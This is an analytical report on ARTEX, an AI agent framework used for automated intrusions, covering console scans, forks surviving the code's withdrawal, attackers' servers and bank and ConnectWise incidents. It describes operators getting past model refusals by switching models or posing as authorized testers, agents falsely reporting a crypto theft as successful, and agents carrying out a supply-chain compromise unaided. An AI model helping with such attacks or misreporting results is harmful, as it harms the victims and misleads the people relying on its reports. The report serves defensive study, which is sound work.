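Consoles run by beginners and careless criminals are probably overrepresented in the scans, because careful attackers have more reason to hide their consoles than students or researchers do. This limits what anyone can infer from the language figures.

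The count of 8,427 may be higher or lower than the number of ARTEX installations, because the errors run in both directions and nobody knows which are larger. As a count of separate operators with exposed consoles, most of the known errors make it too high, because moved servers and cloned machines both give one operator several addresses. Intezer wrote on its blog that "ARTEX puts AI-driven attacks in thousands of hands", but a count of addresses cannot establish that. Thousands of people may well have installed ARTEX, but some of them did so to stop attacks.

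### Comparison with other frameworks

Intezer used the same icon method over the same period to count other AI attack frameworks. According to The Hacker News, ARTEX had by far the highest count, even though it was the newest. The article adds that the totals for PentAGI and Cairn are too low because people were already running them before 1 June.

That is true of the totals since each framework's release, which would also include consoles that had disappeared before June. It matters less for comparing the frameworks between June and November, because a PentAGI console that started in May and was still running in June would appear in the data.

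Differences in design may matter more. The icon method works only for frameworks whose web page has its own icon, and it works best when forks keep that icon. If one framework's console is open to the whole internet by default and another's is open only to the user's own machine, a scan will find more of the first even if equal numbers of people use both. ARTEX's lead is wide enough that such differences may not reverse it, but they could easily change its size.

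The counts also overlap, so adding them would not give the number of people using AI attack frameworks. Poireault reports that 70 of the 1,465 ARTEX hosts in the Censys scan, almost 5%, were also running CyberStrikeAI, and a sum would count those machines twice.

The ranking also does not measure how much harm each framework does. Cairn has far fewer exposed consoles than ARTEX, but Sabin reported that Palo Alto Networks found Chinese-speaking hackers had used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September. In August, fewer than 10 new ARTEX consoles appeared each week.

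### Consoles, attackers and attacks

A crawler usually sees only a console's first page, which looks the same whether ARTEX is busy or idle. ARTEX can do nothing until its operator connects a language model, and the scan results do not show whether that has happened. So some of the 8,427 consoles may never have sent a request to a target.

According to the headline of Poireault's article, ARTEX "activity" far exceeds reported campaigns. Censys's evidence supports only the narrower claim that there were many more installations than the few known campaigns would suggest. Most attacks with ARTEX may go unreported, or most people who install it may never attack anyone. The number of consoles is consistent with either explanation, and both are probably true to some extent.

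The scan results contain a few clues about intent. In the Censys data, about one in ten ARTEX hosts also ran another program that Censys classes as a threat, but legitimate testers use some of the same programs. Hosts without such a program are just as ambiguous, because an attacker can keep other tools on a separate machine.

The number of consoles is also a poor guide to the number of victims. CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, and that group could have used one console or dozens. A few groups working at that pace could do more damage than thousands of people who install ARTEX out of curiosity, so attacks could rise sharply while the number of consoles stayed flat, or fall while it kept growing.

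## Repository records: why withdrawing the code did not stop the copying

The original ARTEX repository was public for 74 days, from 26 July until it went offline on 8 October. By then, other people held copies that its developer could not delete. Anyone who installed ARTEX after that date had either saved the code earlier or got it from someone other than Autumn-27, and neither was difficult.

### What the developer could withdraw

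Autumn-27 explained the withdrawal in a statement on GitHub dated 8 October. The developer denied any connection with the attacks and wrote that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent", in the translation Cox quotes. In the last line, the developer announced that ARTEX would get no more updates and would become closed source, with its code kept private. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) gives this line in the original Chinese.

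Developers who close a project's source usually plan to keep working on it, perhaps as a paid product, but Autumn-27 also announced that there would be no more updates. GitHub's records don't show whether Autumn-27 meant to continue the project or abandon it. As YAC News points out, the site shows the same "not found" page for a deleted repository as for one that its owner has made private.

Withdrawing a public repository has almost no effect on its existing forks. According to GitHub's documentation, when an owner deletes a public repository, its public forks survive, and GitHub makes one of them the new parent of the others. When an owner makes a public repository private, GitHub detaches the public forks and leaves them public. Deleting a repository also deletes its private forks only if the repository itself is private.

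Autumn-27 had also given up most legal means of getting copies removed. According to YAC News, the developer released ARTEX under the AGPL-3.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change, share or sell a program. They must keep the developer's notices and make their own version's source code available on the same terms. As long as they comply, the developer can't revoke the permission. The move to closed source could therefore apply only to code Autumn-27 had not yet published.

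Copyright complaints are the usual way to get code taken off GitHub, but they depend on somebody having copied without permission, and everyone who forked ARTEX had permission. Autumn-27 could complain about a copy that broke the licence, for example by removing the author's name, but not about one that followed the licence, even if it was popular with criminals.

### Forks, translations and a paid edition

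The FBI lists forks, localized versions, archived copies and a commercial edition among the ways ARTEX stayed available. Some archives save public repositories automatically, so a copy can outlast the original even if nobody chose to keep it. Many people presumably also have the code on their own computers, where no platform can delete it.

The English translation became far more popular than the original. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, according to The Hacker News, while the original had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its ten weeks. The translation therefore gained at least nine times as many stars in less than seven weeks. The comparison slightly favors the translation, because the original was online mostly before ARTEX was in the news.

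Much of the copying seems to have come in a late burst, around the time of the FBI's alert and the news coverage that followed, rather than in a rush to save the code when the original disappeared. On 20 November the translation gained a new fork about every two minutes, which would be roughly 700 in a day if that pace held. Its 6,900 forks since 8 October averaged only about 150 a day.

The weekly number of new consoles found in the scans stayed fairly level despite the burst of forking. Some people fork a repository as a bookmark, and automated accounts can inflate both forks and stars, so a sudden rise in either does not necessarily mean more use.

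Anyone trying to remove ARTEX from GitHub by searching for its name would miss many copies. ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for tampering, analysed 184 compiled copies and sorted them into 11 families built on the same core. YAC News reports that some went by AntiFox or ScopeWeaver and that others were disguised with innocuous page titles. Whoever maintains a family can also keep fixing faults and adding features after development of the original has stopped.

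The commercial version is the least clear of the routes. According to YAC News, the FBI and Google both mention a paid edition called ARTEX PRO, but neither names its seller. The Hacker News lists "ARTEX-Pro" among the renamed forks. These may be the same product, because the licence allows other people to sell forks. They may also be different, since Autumn-27, who owns the copyright in the original code, could sell a closed version that nobody else may legally copy. The 8 October announcement is consistent with such a plan but is not evidence of one.

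### Why people keep hosting copies

Cox interviewed two people who publish versions of ARTEX. One, who uses the name Racem, refused to remove the repository because the code was "already copied everywhere". Racem argued that taking it down would remove a maintained version and its fixes, while the capability would remain available. Racem did not dispute the harm that the FBI describes, and said that the tool automates much of the manual work of a penetration test, which makes it useful and is also why some people misuse it.

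Racem is probably right about the effect of removing one copy, but everyone who hosts ARTEX can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the code stays available. The argument is also weaker for a maintained copy than for an abandoned one. A program that nobody repairs gradually stops working with new models and tools, so a maintainer keeps ARTEX usable in a way that an old archive does not. The fixes help everyone who runs the software, including attackers, because they can close holes that defenders might have used to break into the attackers' consoles.

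The other host, Jiwoo Jung, is the chief technology officer of an AI marketing company. On 3 November someone wrote publicly on Jung's project page that an attacker had used ARTEX against their service. They asked Jung to take the project down or restrict it until it had safeguards. Jung replied that the project would stay up, pointed to its terms requiring authorized use, and suggested going to the police, whom the person had already contacted.

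Jung told Cox that tools like ARTEX do days of skilled work in hours, and that defenders therefore need to understand and be able to detect them. Research on ARTEX gives this some support. Baldur Security, for example, found ARTEX's flaws in a copy made after the withdrawal. But defenders could also study a tool that its maintainer shared only with people who gave their names, so Jung's reasoning supports giving ARTEX to researchers but doesn't by itself justify making it available to everyone.

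### The backdoored copy

People who download ARTEX from strangers put their own computers at risk. Someone uploaded a ready-to-run ARTEX package with a hidden backdoor to Docker Hub, a public library of software containers. The backdoor gave outsiders control of the computer running the package, which had about 9,000 downloads. Between 2 and 4 November, 62 ARTEX installations reachable from the internet were running the tampered version. YAC News takes these figures from a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The note relied on an independent researcher's disclosure to The Hacker News.

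The 9,000 downloads probably overstate the number of victims, because Docker Hub counts repeated downloads by the same person or by automated systems, and many people may have tried the package once and deleted it. The 62 installations are a minimum, because a scan would miss any behind a firewall. They are about 4% of the 1,465 exposed hosts that Censys reported in the same week, which suggests that most operators with exposed consoles got ARTEX elsewhere.

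The Cloud Security Alliance found no public report of anyone using the backdoor. Anyone who did could take the operator's keys and findings, as they could by exploiting the flaws in ARTEX itself. A backdoor also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack, because the person who rented the server may not have sent the attack.

The withdrawal probably made this kind of trap easier to set. While the official repository existed, a cautious user could compare a download with it or build the program from the original code. Now newcomers have to choose among copies uploaded by strangers, and star and download counts are a poor guide to which ones are safe. But the scan dates do not show whether this package appeared before or after 8 October.

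### Did the withdrawal cause the growth?

Most of the consoles Intezer counted first appeared after the withdrawal, but whether the withdrawal contributed to the growth depends on how many would have appeared if Autumn-27 had left the repository up.

The withdrawal increased the spread only if a good number of the later operators installed ARTEX because of it. Some people hurry to save and repost whatever is about to disappear, and an author who disowns a tool as a weapon also publicizes it. The translation is the most concrete possible example, if the translator published it because the original was going away. It came out on the same day, but this is weak evidence because the translator may have been working on it for weeks, or may have had a language model produce it in an afternoon.

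The translation cannot account for most of the growth. Even without the estimated 1,600 consoles with an English interface, nearly 900 new consoles a week appeared after the withdrawal, compared with about 140 a week in the five weeks before it.

The withdrawal could also have slowed the spread, even though the numbers rose, because still more people might have installed ARTEX if an official, regularly updated version had remained available. The scans are compatible with that. The weekly number of new consoles had been doubling roughly every nine days between August and October, but it levelled off at about the time the repository disappeared. Another six weeks of growth at that rate would have brought more than 20,000 new consoles a week by late November. But few tools keep growing that fast, and demand may have levelled off because most of the interested people had already installed ARTEX.

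The remaining possibility is that the withdrawal made almost no difference. In that case, the later operators wanted ARTEX for other reasons and got it from a fork because it was no longer available from Autumn-27. The FBI writes that the developer acted after "public disclosure of malicious usage", so the same reports of attacks may have led the developer to withdraw the code and other people to look for it. Use of ARTEX could then have risen after the withdrawal without the withdrawal causing the rise.

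Publicity does not fully explain the spread either. Check Point and Censys (in the report by Lake) published their findings within hours of each other on 5 November. Four days later, TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* claimed in its headline that copies had "leaked online for anyone to use". This was misleading, because the researchers had found consoles reachable from the internet, not leaked copies of the code, but it may well have sent people looking for copies. The FBI's alert followed on 13 November. If this publicity had strongly increased installations, the weekly number of new consoles should have risen well above its October level, but it did not.

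The reports of early October may have had more effect, since they reached people who had never heard of ARTEX. Most builds were in Chinese, which suggests that English-language news may not have been the coverage that mattered most. Discussion on Chinese forums could have driven the October rise and left little trace in English-language accounts.

Weekly totals are too coarse to separate these explanations. Daily counts for each version would help a little. If installations had already jumped on 6 or 7 October, the attack reports would be the better explanation. A jump on 8 October would fit the withdrawal and the translation equally well. A stronger test would compare ARTEX with a similar framework that got the same publicity but stayed online, ideally one that appealed to the same users.

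The simplest of the three explanations is that the withdrawal made little difference. The code was available elsewhere on the day the repository disappeared, the number of consoles was already growing fast, and most later operators ran builds in the original language. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and a moderate effect in either direction would be hard to detect.

### The withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

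The second withdrawal came seven weeks after the first. ThreatBook announced on 30 September that it had acquired CyberStrikeAI, and on 26 November that it was ending the open-source version, according to its *News Releases*. Attackers had used CyberStrikeAI too, and ThreatBook gave this abuse as its reason for the withdrawal. The project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars on an archived page of 10 October cited by The Hacker News, so the final numbers were probably somewhat higher.

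ThreatBook also had a commercial reason to withdraw the code. In mid-October it had launched RedAgents, a product that combines AI tools for penetration testing, and it presented CyberStrikeAI Pro, a part of RedAgents, as the replacement for the free version. It may have sincerely wanted to stop criminals from using its software as well as to have customers pay for it. ThreatBook warned users that forks might be unsafe. This warning was reasonable, as the backdoored copy of ARTEX shows, but it also favoured ThreatBook's official product.

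ThreatBook said that it had permanently removed the platform "from open source communities such as GitHub", but it had removed only its own repositories. Independent forks were still online when The Hacker News reported the withdrawal four days later, even though ThreatBook had a legal department and a paid alternative to offer.

CyberStrikeAI may eventually help show whether withdrawing a framework makes it spread. Intezer's data stop on 24 November, two days before ThreatBook acted, so they describe CyberStrikeAI's spread before any withdrawal. If researchers repeat the count and find that new CyberStrikeAI consoles kept appearing at the earlier rate, it will be harder to argue that withdrawal alone has this effect. A sudden rise would be more ambiguous, because official warnings about CyberStrikeAI came out in the same weeks.

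In early October CyberStrikeAI had about four times as many stars as ARTEX, yet Intezer found far more ARTEX consoles over the following weeks.

### When GitHub removes the code

In both of these cases the owner acted, but an episode from May 2026 suggests that removal by GitHub can also come too late to prevent copying. On 12 May someone used several GitHub accounts, probably hijacked, to publish the source code of Shai-Hulud, a program that steals passwords and spreads by inserting itself into other people's software packages. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) attributes the program to a criminal group called TeamPCP. GitHub apparently removed the code soon afterwards, but several people had already forked it, and Datadog Security Labs had obtained a copy.

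ARTEX had been public for more than ten weeks when it was withdrawn. Shai-Hulud was public only briefly, but its code had already spread by the time it was removed. Fast removal still helps, because a handful of forks is much easier to trace than thousands, and a program that few people have seen gets fewer translations and improvements.

Repeated removals also have limits. A French group representing film and television rights holders has tried to get the code of Movix, a piracy site, off GitHub. Van der Sar reports in *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns* that GitHub had recently removed another 38 forks after the group cited a Paris court order, and that a fresh copy was still online. The group had a strong reason to keep looking, and nobody pursuing copies of ARTEX has an equally simple legal claim. The removals may still have made Movix's code harder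 to find for people who were only mildly interested, but Van der Sar does not report how many people used it before and after.

GitHub's policy on attack tools goes back to a dispute in March 2021, when the site removed a researcher's demonstration of how to break into Microsoft Exchange email servers. Many security researchers objected, some of them because Microsoft owns GitHub. In June, GitHub published new rules that explicitly allowed "dual-use" code, which has both defensive and harmful uses, but prohibited using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that were causing technical harm. If people abused a dual-use project very widely, GitHub could restrict access to it, normally by requiring visitors to log in, and could remove it as a last resort.

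ARTEX does not fit that exception well. The 2021 rules were mainly aimed at attackers who use GitHub as part of an attack, for example by storing a malicious file there for victims' computers to download. An ARTEX operator downloads the code once and runs it on a separate server, so removing the repository would not interrupt an attack in progress. Shai-Hulud was an easier case because its operators published it through hijacked accounts and designed it to store stolen data on GitHub.

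GitHub seems to have left the best-known copies of ARTEX online for at least six weeks. Users were still forking the English translation on 20 November, and Racem's and Jung's versions were online when Cox wrote about them on 23 November. GitHub may have removed less prominent copies during that time.

### The case for and against publishing

Supporters of open attack tools usually point to their long history. Testers have used Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attacks, for more than twenty years to find weaknesses before criminals do. Russian state hackers have used it too, as Cox notes, and most of the security profession still values it. Well-funded attackers can build or buy their own tools, so keeping a tool private may mostly hurt defenders with small budgets, such as a hospital that cannot afford an outside tester.

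How far this history applies to ARTEX depends on how much its agents add to what older tools could do. A Metasploit user still has to interpret results and choose the next step, which is an obstacle for many would-be criminals. If agents remove that obstacle, publishing a tool helps unskilled attackers more than it used to, and the comparison with older tools is less reassuring. Publication also helps unskilled defenders more, but they cannot benefit as quickly, because an agent can find a weakness in a few hours, while fixing it may require a company to test the repair, schedule downtime and persuade a supplier to cooperate.

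Opponents of publication must account for how easily a competent programmer could write something similar. ARTEX connects existing models to existing scanners, and its documentation cites Cairn as a design reference, according to YAC News. Keeping one such project private would not have stopped the idea from spreading. It might have delayed access to a finished framework for people who could not build one themselves, and a delay of several months is useful to defenders who take advantage of it.

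Developers also have options between full publication and secrecy. Autumn-27 could have released ARTEX with its approval step switched on and its limits on targets enforced, or shared the complete version only with known testers. Determined attackers would have removed such controls from the code, or had a language model remove them. The controls would still have made the tool safer for the honest testers it was meant for, and careless users would have needed some effort to bypass them. Developers can make these choices only before the first release, because they cannot later add conditions to copies that other people already have under an open-source licence.

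## Attackers' own servers: models, tools and operators

Much of the evidence on what operators do with ARTEX comes from servers they failed to secure. Gibson (2026) reports in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* that Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose full databases were open to the internet. Check Point's researchers could read the operators' instructions, see which models the operators had connected and follow the agents' steps.

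### How researchers get this material

ARTEX stores its records in a database on the operator's server, and a misconfigured server can leave that database readable to anyone. Attackers also expose files outside ARTEX. Python includes a simple file server for moving files between machines, and it shows a folder's contents to any visitor until somebody turns it off. Researchers call such a folder an open directory. *Open Directory Stages NGINX Rift and Ghost CMS Exploits*, from the security company Hunt.io, describes one with 572 files. Hunt.io's researchers found another by examining control servers that a different company had already documented, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

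These servers are not a representative sample. Ten databases are equivalent to about 0.6% of the 1,608 live consoles Check Point counted, and all ten belong to people who made a serious mistake. Researchers also have more reason to write about a server full of stolen data than about one a student used twice.

The databases may also make attacks look more automated than they usually are, because people careless enough to leave a database open may be less likely than others to supervise their agents. The databases also record only what happens inside ARTEX. If an operator tried a stolen password by hand in another program, the intrusion would look more automated than it was.

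### What the operators asked for

In most operations Check Point observed, the operator stepped in only to ask about progress or occasionally change priorities. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the costs and results of several campaigns.

One campaign ran from 14 to 29 October against ten services that sell signing certificates for iPhone apps. iPhones normally won't run an app without a valid signature, so people use these services to install apps from outside Apple's store. The agents stole more than 300 certificates, but only three were usable. The campaign used 36 billion tokens and cost roughly $700 to $1,500, or 2 to 4 cents per million tokens and about $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

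Another operator gave the agents 292 objectives and told them to send any cryptocurrency they could steal to the operator's wallet. Over four days the agents produced 400,791 messages and 230 findings without further prompting, but the wallet stayed empty. Some agents reported a successful theft because a website's software had returned a positive response, although no money had moved. At the certificate campaign's token price, the 167.5 million tokens used would have cost less than $10.

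A five-day campaign against 13 sites that trade in hijacked game accounts was more productive. The agents found over 190,000 sets of login details for the game Honor of Kings, and a spot check suggested that about 6,000 still worked. The operator paid $180 to $360, or 3 to 6 cents per working account.

The most serious case began with a search for a way into a cryptocurrency wallet holding about $600,000. The agents found exposed cloud keys and used them to overwrite files at a service that distributes iPhone apps. Gibson calls this a supply-chain compromise that the agents identified and executed independently. The owners restored the original files, and Antipov mentions no customer who received an altered app.

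### Which models operators choose

The FBI wrote that Chinese models are the most common on ARTEX installations controlled by attackers, and that DeepSeek's Flash family dominates. It said this is because the models are capable enough, cost relatively little, and show no visible guardrails (safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests) when the operator presents the work as penetration testing.

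The FBI's statement probably does not independently confirm Check Point's findings. In its alert, the FBI attributes the statement to outside sources and cites one of them for an attack on an iPhone app service that closely matches the case in Check Point's databases.

DeepSeek Flash models appeared most often in those databases too, while three of the ten installations had American models configured. With only ten installations, the share of all operators with an American model could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, even if Check Point had picked the installations at random.

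Other attackers' servers show more use of American models. The DFIR Report's *bissa scanner exposed ai assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (2026) describes a server with more than 13,000 files, whose operator was collecting login details from many victims. That operator relied daily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and on another agent, OpenClaw. In the case Cybersecurity News reported in August, the operator used Claude Code to run commands and DeepSeek to plan the attack and write code for avoiding detection. Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek as the main agent but had configured several other models. None of these three cases is known to involve ARTEX, but Poireault notes that CrowdStrike found Claude used alongside ARTEX in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions.

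Price may explain much of the difference. An operator who leaves agents running for two weeks needs billions of tokens, and the leading American models usually cost many times as much as DeepSeek's cheaper ones. Someone who consults a model while doing most of the work by hand can afford a better one.

A Chinese model on a server is weak evidence of who runs the server or why. Joensen also used a Chinese model when testing ARTEX against Baldur Security's own website in Denmark.

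### Refusals, bans and resold access

Check Point saw guardrails take effect only while an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Because ARTEX works with many models, the operator had to do little more than change settings to get around the refusals. The refusals may still have reduced the harm if the replacement models were less capable, but the published findings do not compare the results before and after the switch.

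Attackers were already disguising their work as authorized testing before ARTEX existed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations after telling the model that it worked for a legitimate security company. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organizations, which it could do because every request had passed through its systems. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models (the files needed to run them), so an operator can use them through another company or on rented hardware, where DeepSeek can't ban anyone. Antipov mentions no action by DeepSeek or any other model company against the accounts in the databases.

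Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers attackers' misuse of Google's own Gemini models and of other companies' tools. Reports from model makers can draw on account records that outsiders never see. They are less useful for comparing safeguards between companies, because each company knows much more about its own customers than about its competitors'.

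Joensen's copy of ARTEX reached its model through OpenRouter, a legitimate service that passes requests to many model companies. Intermediaries like this make misuse harder to trace, because the model company may not know which customer sent a request. If the company bans an intermediary's account, it also cuts off honest customers, and the attacker can switch to another intermediary.

Censys found software for running such a gateway or reselling access on 43 of its 1,465 ARTEX hosts (2.9%). Poireault takes this as a sign that access to models is becoming part of attackers' infrastructure. But the software may instead serve people in mainland China who have no interest in hacking and use resellers because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. The software alone does not show whether its operator bought the underlying accounts or stole them.

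### Tools on the same servers

Of the 1,465 ARTEX hosts in the Censys scan, 155 (10.6%) also ran at least one other program that Censys categorizes as a threat. TechRadar reported this as "at least a tenth" of the ARTEX copies being used alongside other malicious tools.

"Malicious" is too strong for some of these programs. The Censys category includes other AI attack frameworks, which testers also use, and ScopeSentry, a program that finds an organization's systems and scans them for weaknesses. ARTEX's own developer maintains ScopeSentry, so a tester might easily install both. Of the 155 hosts, 70 had CyberStrikeAI. The other 85, or 5.8% of all the ARTEX hosts, had only other programs in the category.

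The percentage with a second program is higher when counting separate installations instead of hosts. About 650 of the 1,465 hosts looked like clones of each other. If they were identical, a second program on one would normally be on all the others in its group, but only 155 hosts in the whole scan had one. Most of those 155 are therefore probably among the roughly 815 installations that looked distinct, making up as much as 19% of them.

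Researchers found several kinds of tools beside ARTEX:

| Kind of tool | What it is for | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-control programs, such as VShell and AdaptixC2 | Directing machines already broken into | Cisco Talos; Poireault, for Censys |
| GoPhish | Sending fake emails that trick people into giving up passwords | Cisco Talos |
| Implants | Staying on a compromised machine and carrying out the attacker's orders | Poireault, for Censys |
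| Stagers | Fetching and starting a larger program, often an implant | Poireault, for Censys |
| Post-exploitation kits | Collecting passwords and gaining further access after a break-in | Poireault, for Censys |
| Tunnelling tools | Carrying traffic through another machine, often to reach a closed network | Poireault, for Censys |
| Reconnaissance platforms | Listing a target's systems and possible weak points | Poireault, for Censys |

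Open directories on 32 ARTEX hosts, about 2.2% of the total, contained implants, stagers and post-exploitation kits. These tools suggest that the operators were at least preparing to go beyond scanning, though professional testers use them too. The true number of hosts with such tools is probably higher, because most operators do not leave their directories open.

The FBI provides better evidence that some attackers use these programs with ARTEX. It lists VShell and AdaptixC2 among the programs that attackers installed to keep their access during ARTEX intrusions. Hunt.io found AdaptixC2 set up on the server it examined but could not connect it to any particular intrusion.

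### What the servers suggest about the operators

The Chinese interface on most consoles does not show the operator's nationality, because anyone can install the original program. The instructions operators type to the agents are better evidence, because researchers who can read them may be able to recognize a fluent speaker. Fluency still does not establish nationality, since Chinese is widely spoken in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia as well as mainland China, and by many people elsewhere. Unit 42 and CrowdStrike therefore describe attackers as Chinese-speaking rather than Chinese. Documentation has also become weaker evidence of an operator's language, because a model can write it in any language.

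A server's location is even weaker evidence of its operator's nationality. The server Hunt.io examined was in Singapore, but its operator could have rented it from abroad. The two blocks of identical ARTEX hosts also don't show where the people who set them up were.

The targets stored in Check Point's databases included cryptocurrency businesses, gambling sites, payment services and unofficial sellers of iPhone app certificates. Most of the campaigns were opportunistic and aimed at making money. The interest in Honor of Kings, a game most popular in China, suggests that at least one operator knew the Chinese market for game accounts.

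Several of these targets operate in legal grey areas. A site that sells hijacked game accounts is unlikely to call the police or hire investigators after an attack. Exposed databases therefore reveal attacks that incident reports would tend to miss. They may also make ARTEX look more like a tool for petty crime than it is, because groups that attack governments have more reason to secure their servers. Some of those groups still leave servers exposed. The scan and target lists on the server that Hunt.io examined focused on governments, universities, hospitals and banks.

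### How many consoles are malicious

Based on public reports and its own observations, Cisco Talos writes that the main users of ARTEX are financially motivated criminals and attackers with links to China. Testers who attack only their clients' systems rarely appear in reports of attacks, so the statement is better evidence of which attackers use ARTEX than of how many of its users are attackers.

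Companies that record attacks on many customers could get closer to an answer by checking how many console addresses appear in their logs. If an address matched an attack that the customer had not authorized, that would be strong evidence against the console's operator. The companies could conclude much less from finding no match, because Cisco Talos has seen frameworks of this kind use residential proxies, which send traffic through other people's home connections and would keep the console's address out of the victim's logs.

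Without such a comparison, researchers can show strong signs of hostile use for only a few percent of exposed consoles. Check Point's ten databases and the 32 hosts with attack tools in open folders together equal less than 3% of the number of consoles in either company's scan, and even some of those operators may have had permission. The malicious share could be higher or lower than the 10.6%. Attackers certainly run some of the consoles, but on this evidence they could be a small minority of the operators or more than half.

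## Incident reports: intrusions in which ARTEX was used

Investigators can often use a victim's logs to work out what an intruder reached and when, but identifying the intruder's software is harder because ARTEX runs on the attacker's machine. The evidence that ARTEX was used therefore varies widely between cases. It is strongest for a series of thefts from South Korean financial institutions, where investigators also found the attacker's servers.

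### The attacks on South Korean financial institutions

The thefts took place between late September and early October 2026. CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October, the day before Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike linked all the attacks to a single IP address. The server at that address was running ARTEX and had an open directory with instructions in Chinese for a language model to carry out a penetration test. The instructions mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, where the researchers found ARTEX settings and the histories of earlier AI sessions.

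Investigators rarely get such direct evidence that an attacker had ARTEX. The evidence of what the attacker did with it is a little weaker, because a server that runs ARTEX can run other tools from the same address. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), CrowdStrike said only that the attacker had likely used the ARTEX server against the Korean institutions.

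The attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses in particular services and break into them. At one bank the target was a service where loan brokers check the progress of applications, and at another it was a mobile system that employees use for work. CrowdStrike's findings are less clear on whether the agents also copied out the data or the attacker did that by hand.

The attacker also sought help selling the data, asking an AI model about Korean Telegram groups that trade in stolen information. Coker writes that the model was Claude, but it may have been a different one. The sessions ran in Claude Code, which users can connect to other companies' models, and CrowdStrike found that this attacker had used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in some of them.

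Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. The total of 65,000 is close to the FBI's later figure of about 67,000 for the whole campaign. The remaining 2,000 could be customers of other institutions, or one of the banks may have revised its number. Hana Bank and KB Kookmin Bank also had breaches that autumn, but CrowdStrike did not confirm how many organizations this attacker had entered, so the Korean breaches cannot all be assumed to involve ARTEX.

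The reported loss is personal data rather than money from accounts, but the victims may still lose money later. On 6 October, South Korea's Financial Services Commission warned customers of the hacked companies to watch for fake messages and loan scams. Such scams are more convincing when the caller already knows about a real loan application.

CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It inferred the language from the Chinese-language prompts and the use of a tool developed in China, though the prompts are much better evidence than the tool.

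CrowdStrike also identified a possible suspect from a session in which the attacker asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher with a background in Guangdong, a province in southern China. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but could not confirm the link. The résumé could also have been for a friend, or for an invented identity used to apply for jobs.

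South Korean banks responded to the thefts by promising to spend more on AI-powered security. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports a CrowdStrike executive's explanation that AI supplied the hacker's tools but weak security let the hacker in. If that is right, the banks might gain more from finding and repairing their neglected services than from buying new products.

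Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a financially motivated group, Storm-3358, that began using ARTEX against financial organizations in October. The motive, the industry and some of the dates match CrowdStrike's case, but that is not enough to treat the two attackers as one, because many criminals target banks and ARTEX was freely available.

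### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, companies that look after the computers of other, often small, businesses. Its Cloud Backup product, formerly called SkyKick, copies customers' files and email from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. To do this, it needs access to each customer's tenant, their separate area of the cloud service.

The customer grants this access once. After that, the backup application signs in with its own credentials, without an employee typing a password. Someone who steals those credentials can try to enter every tenant that trusts the application.

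Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the October theft to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government. *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants* (Coker, 2026) reports that, from September, the group used ARTEX against hundreds of organizations in industries ranging from aerospace to law. It gained privileged access at some of them, including ConnectWise, and took control of the identities of several ConnectWise cloud applications.

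ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and two days later found that intruders had access to application identities in the Cloud Backup environment. It shut down Cloud Backup and two related services. *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (Palmer, 2026) reported on 19 October that the company was investigating whether the attackers had full access to its clients' environments. ConnectWise began restoring Cloud Backup in stages on 22 October.

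Microsoft says the agents sped up scanning, password guessing and the misuse of applications. Once the group controlled the ConnectWise applications, its agents used the stolen credentials to sign in to customers' tenants. In some tenants the intruders then looked around, added their own credentials so they could return, and changed accounts and privileged roles. It is less clear whether a person chose ConnectWise as a target, or when anyone realized how many other companies the group could reach through it.

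The sign-ins reached 2,900 a minute. At that rate, an attacker could try each of 2,250 tenants once in about 47 seconds. This is far too fast for a security team to respond, but a simple script with the same credentials could have worked through a list just as fast, so the speed isn't evidence of much intelligence. If the agents made a difference, it was more likely in getting the credentials and deciding what to do inside the tenants.

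The password guessing was not very clever either, and a competent person watching the results would have stopped. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports more than 111,000 failed logins on 11 October alone. Some of the guessing was spread over many accounts, but 48 accounts received more than 1,000 failures each, and nearly 98% of all the activity ended in a lockout response. If that share also held on 11 October, only about 2,200 of the day's failures were on accounts that were not already locked.

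Storm-0940 has been active since 2021 and was guessing passwords long before it had ARTEX, but far more discreetly. Microsoft reported in 2024 that the group was using passwords obtained through a network of hijacked home and office routers, which usually tried each account only once a day. With ARTEX, the group seems to have accepted a lot of noise in exchange for speed, or perhaps nobody was supervising the agents closely.

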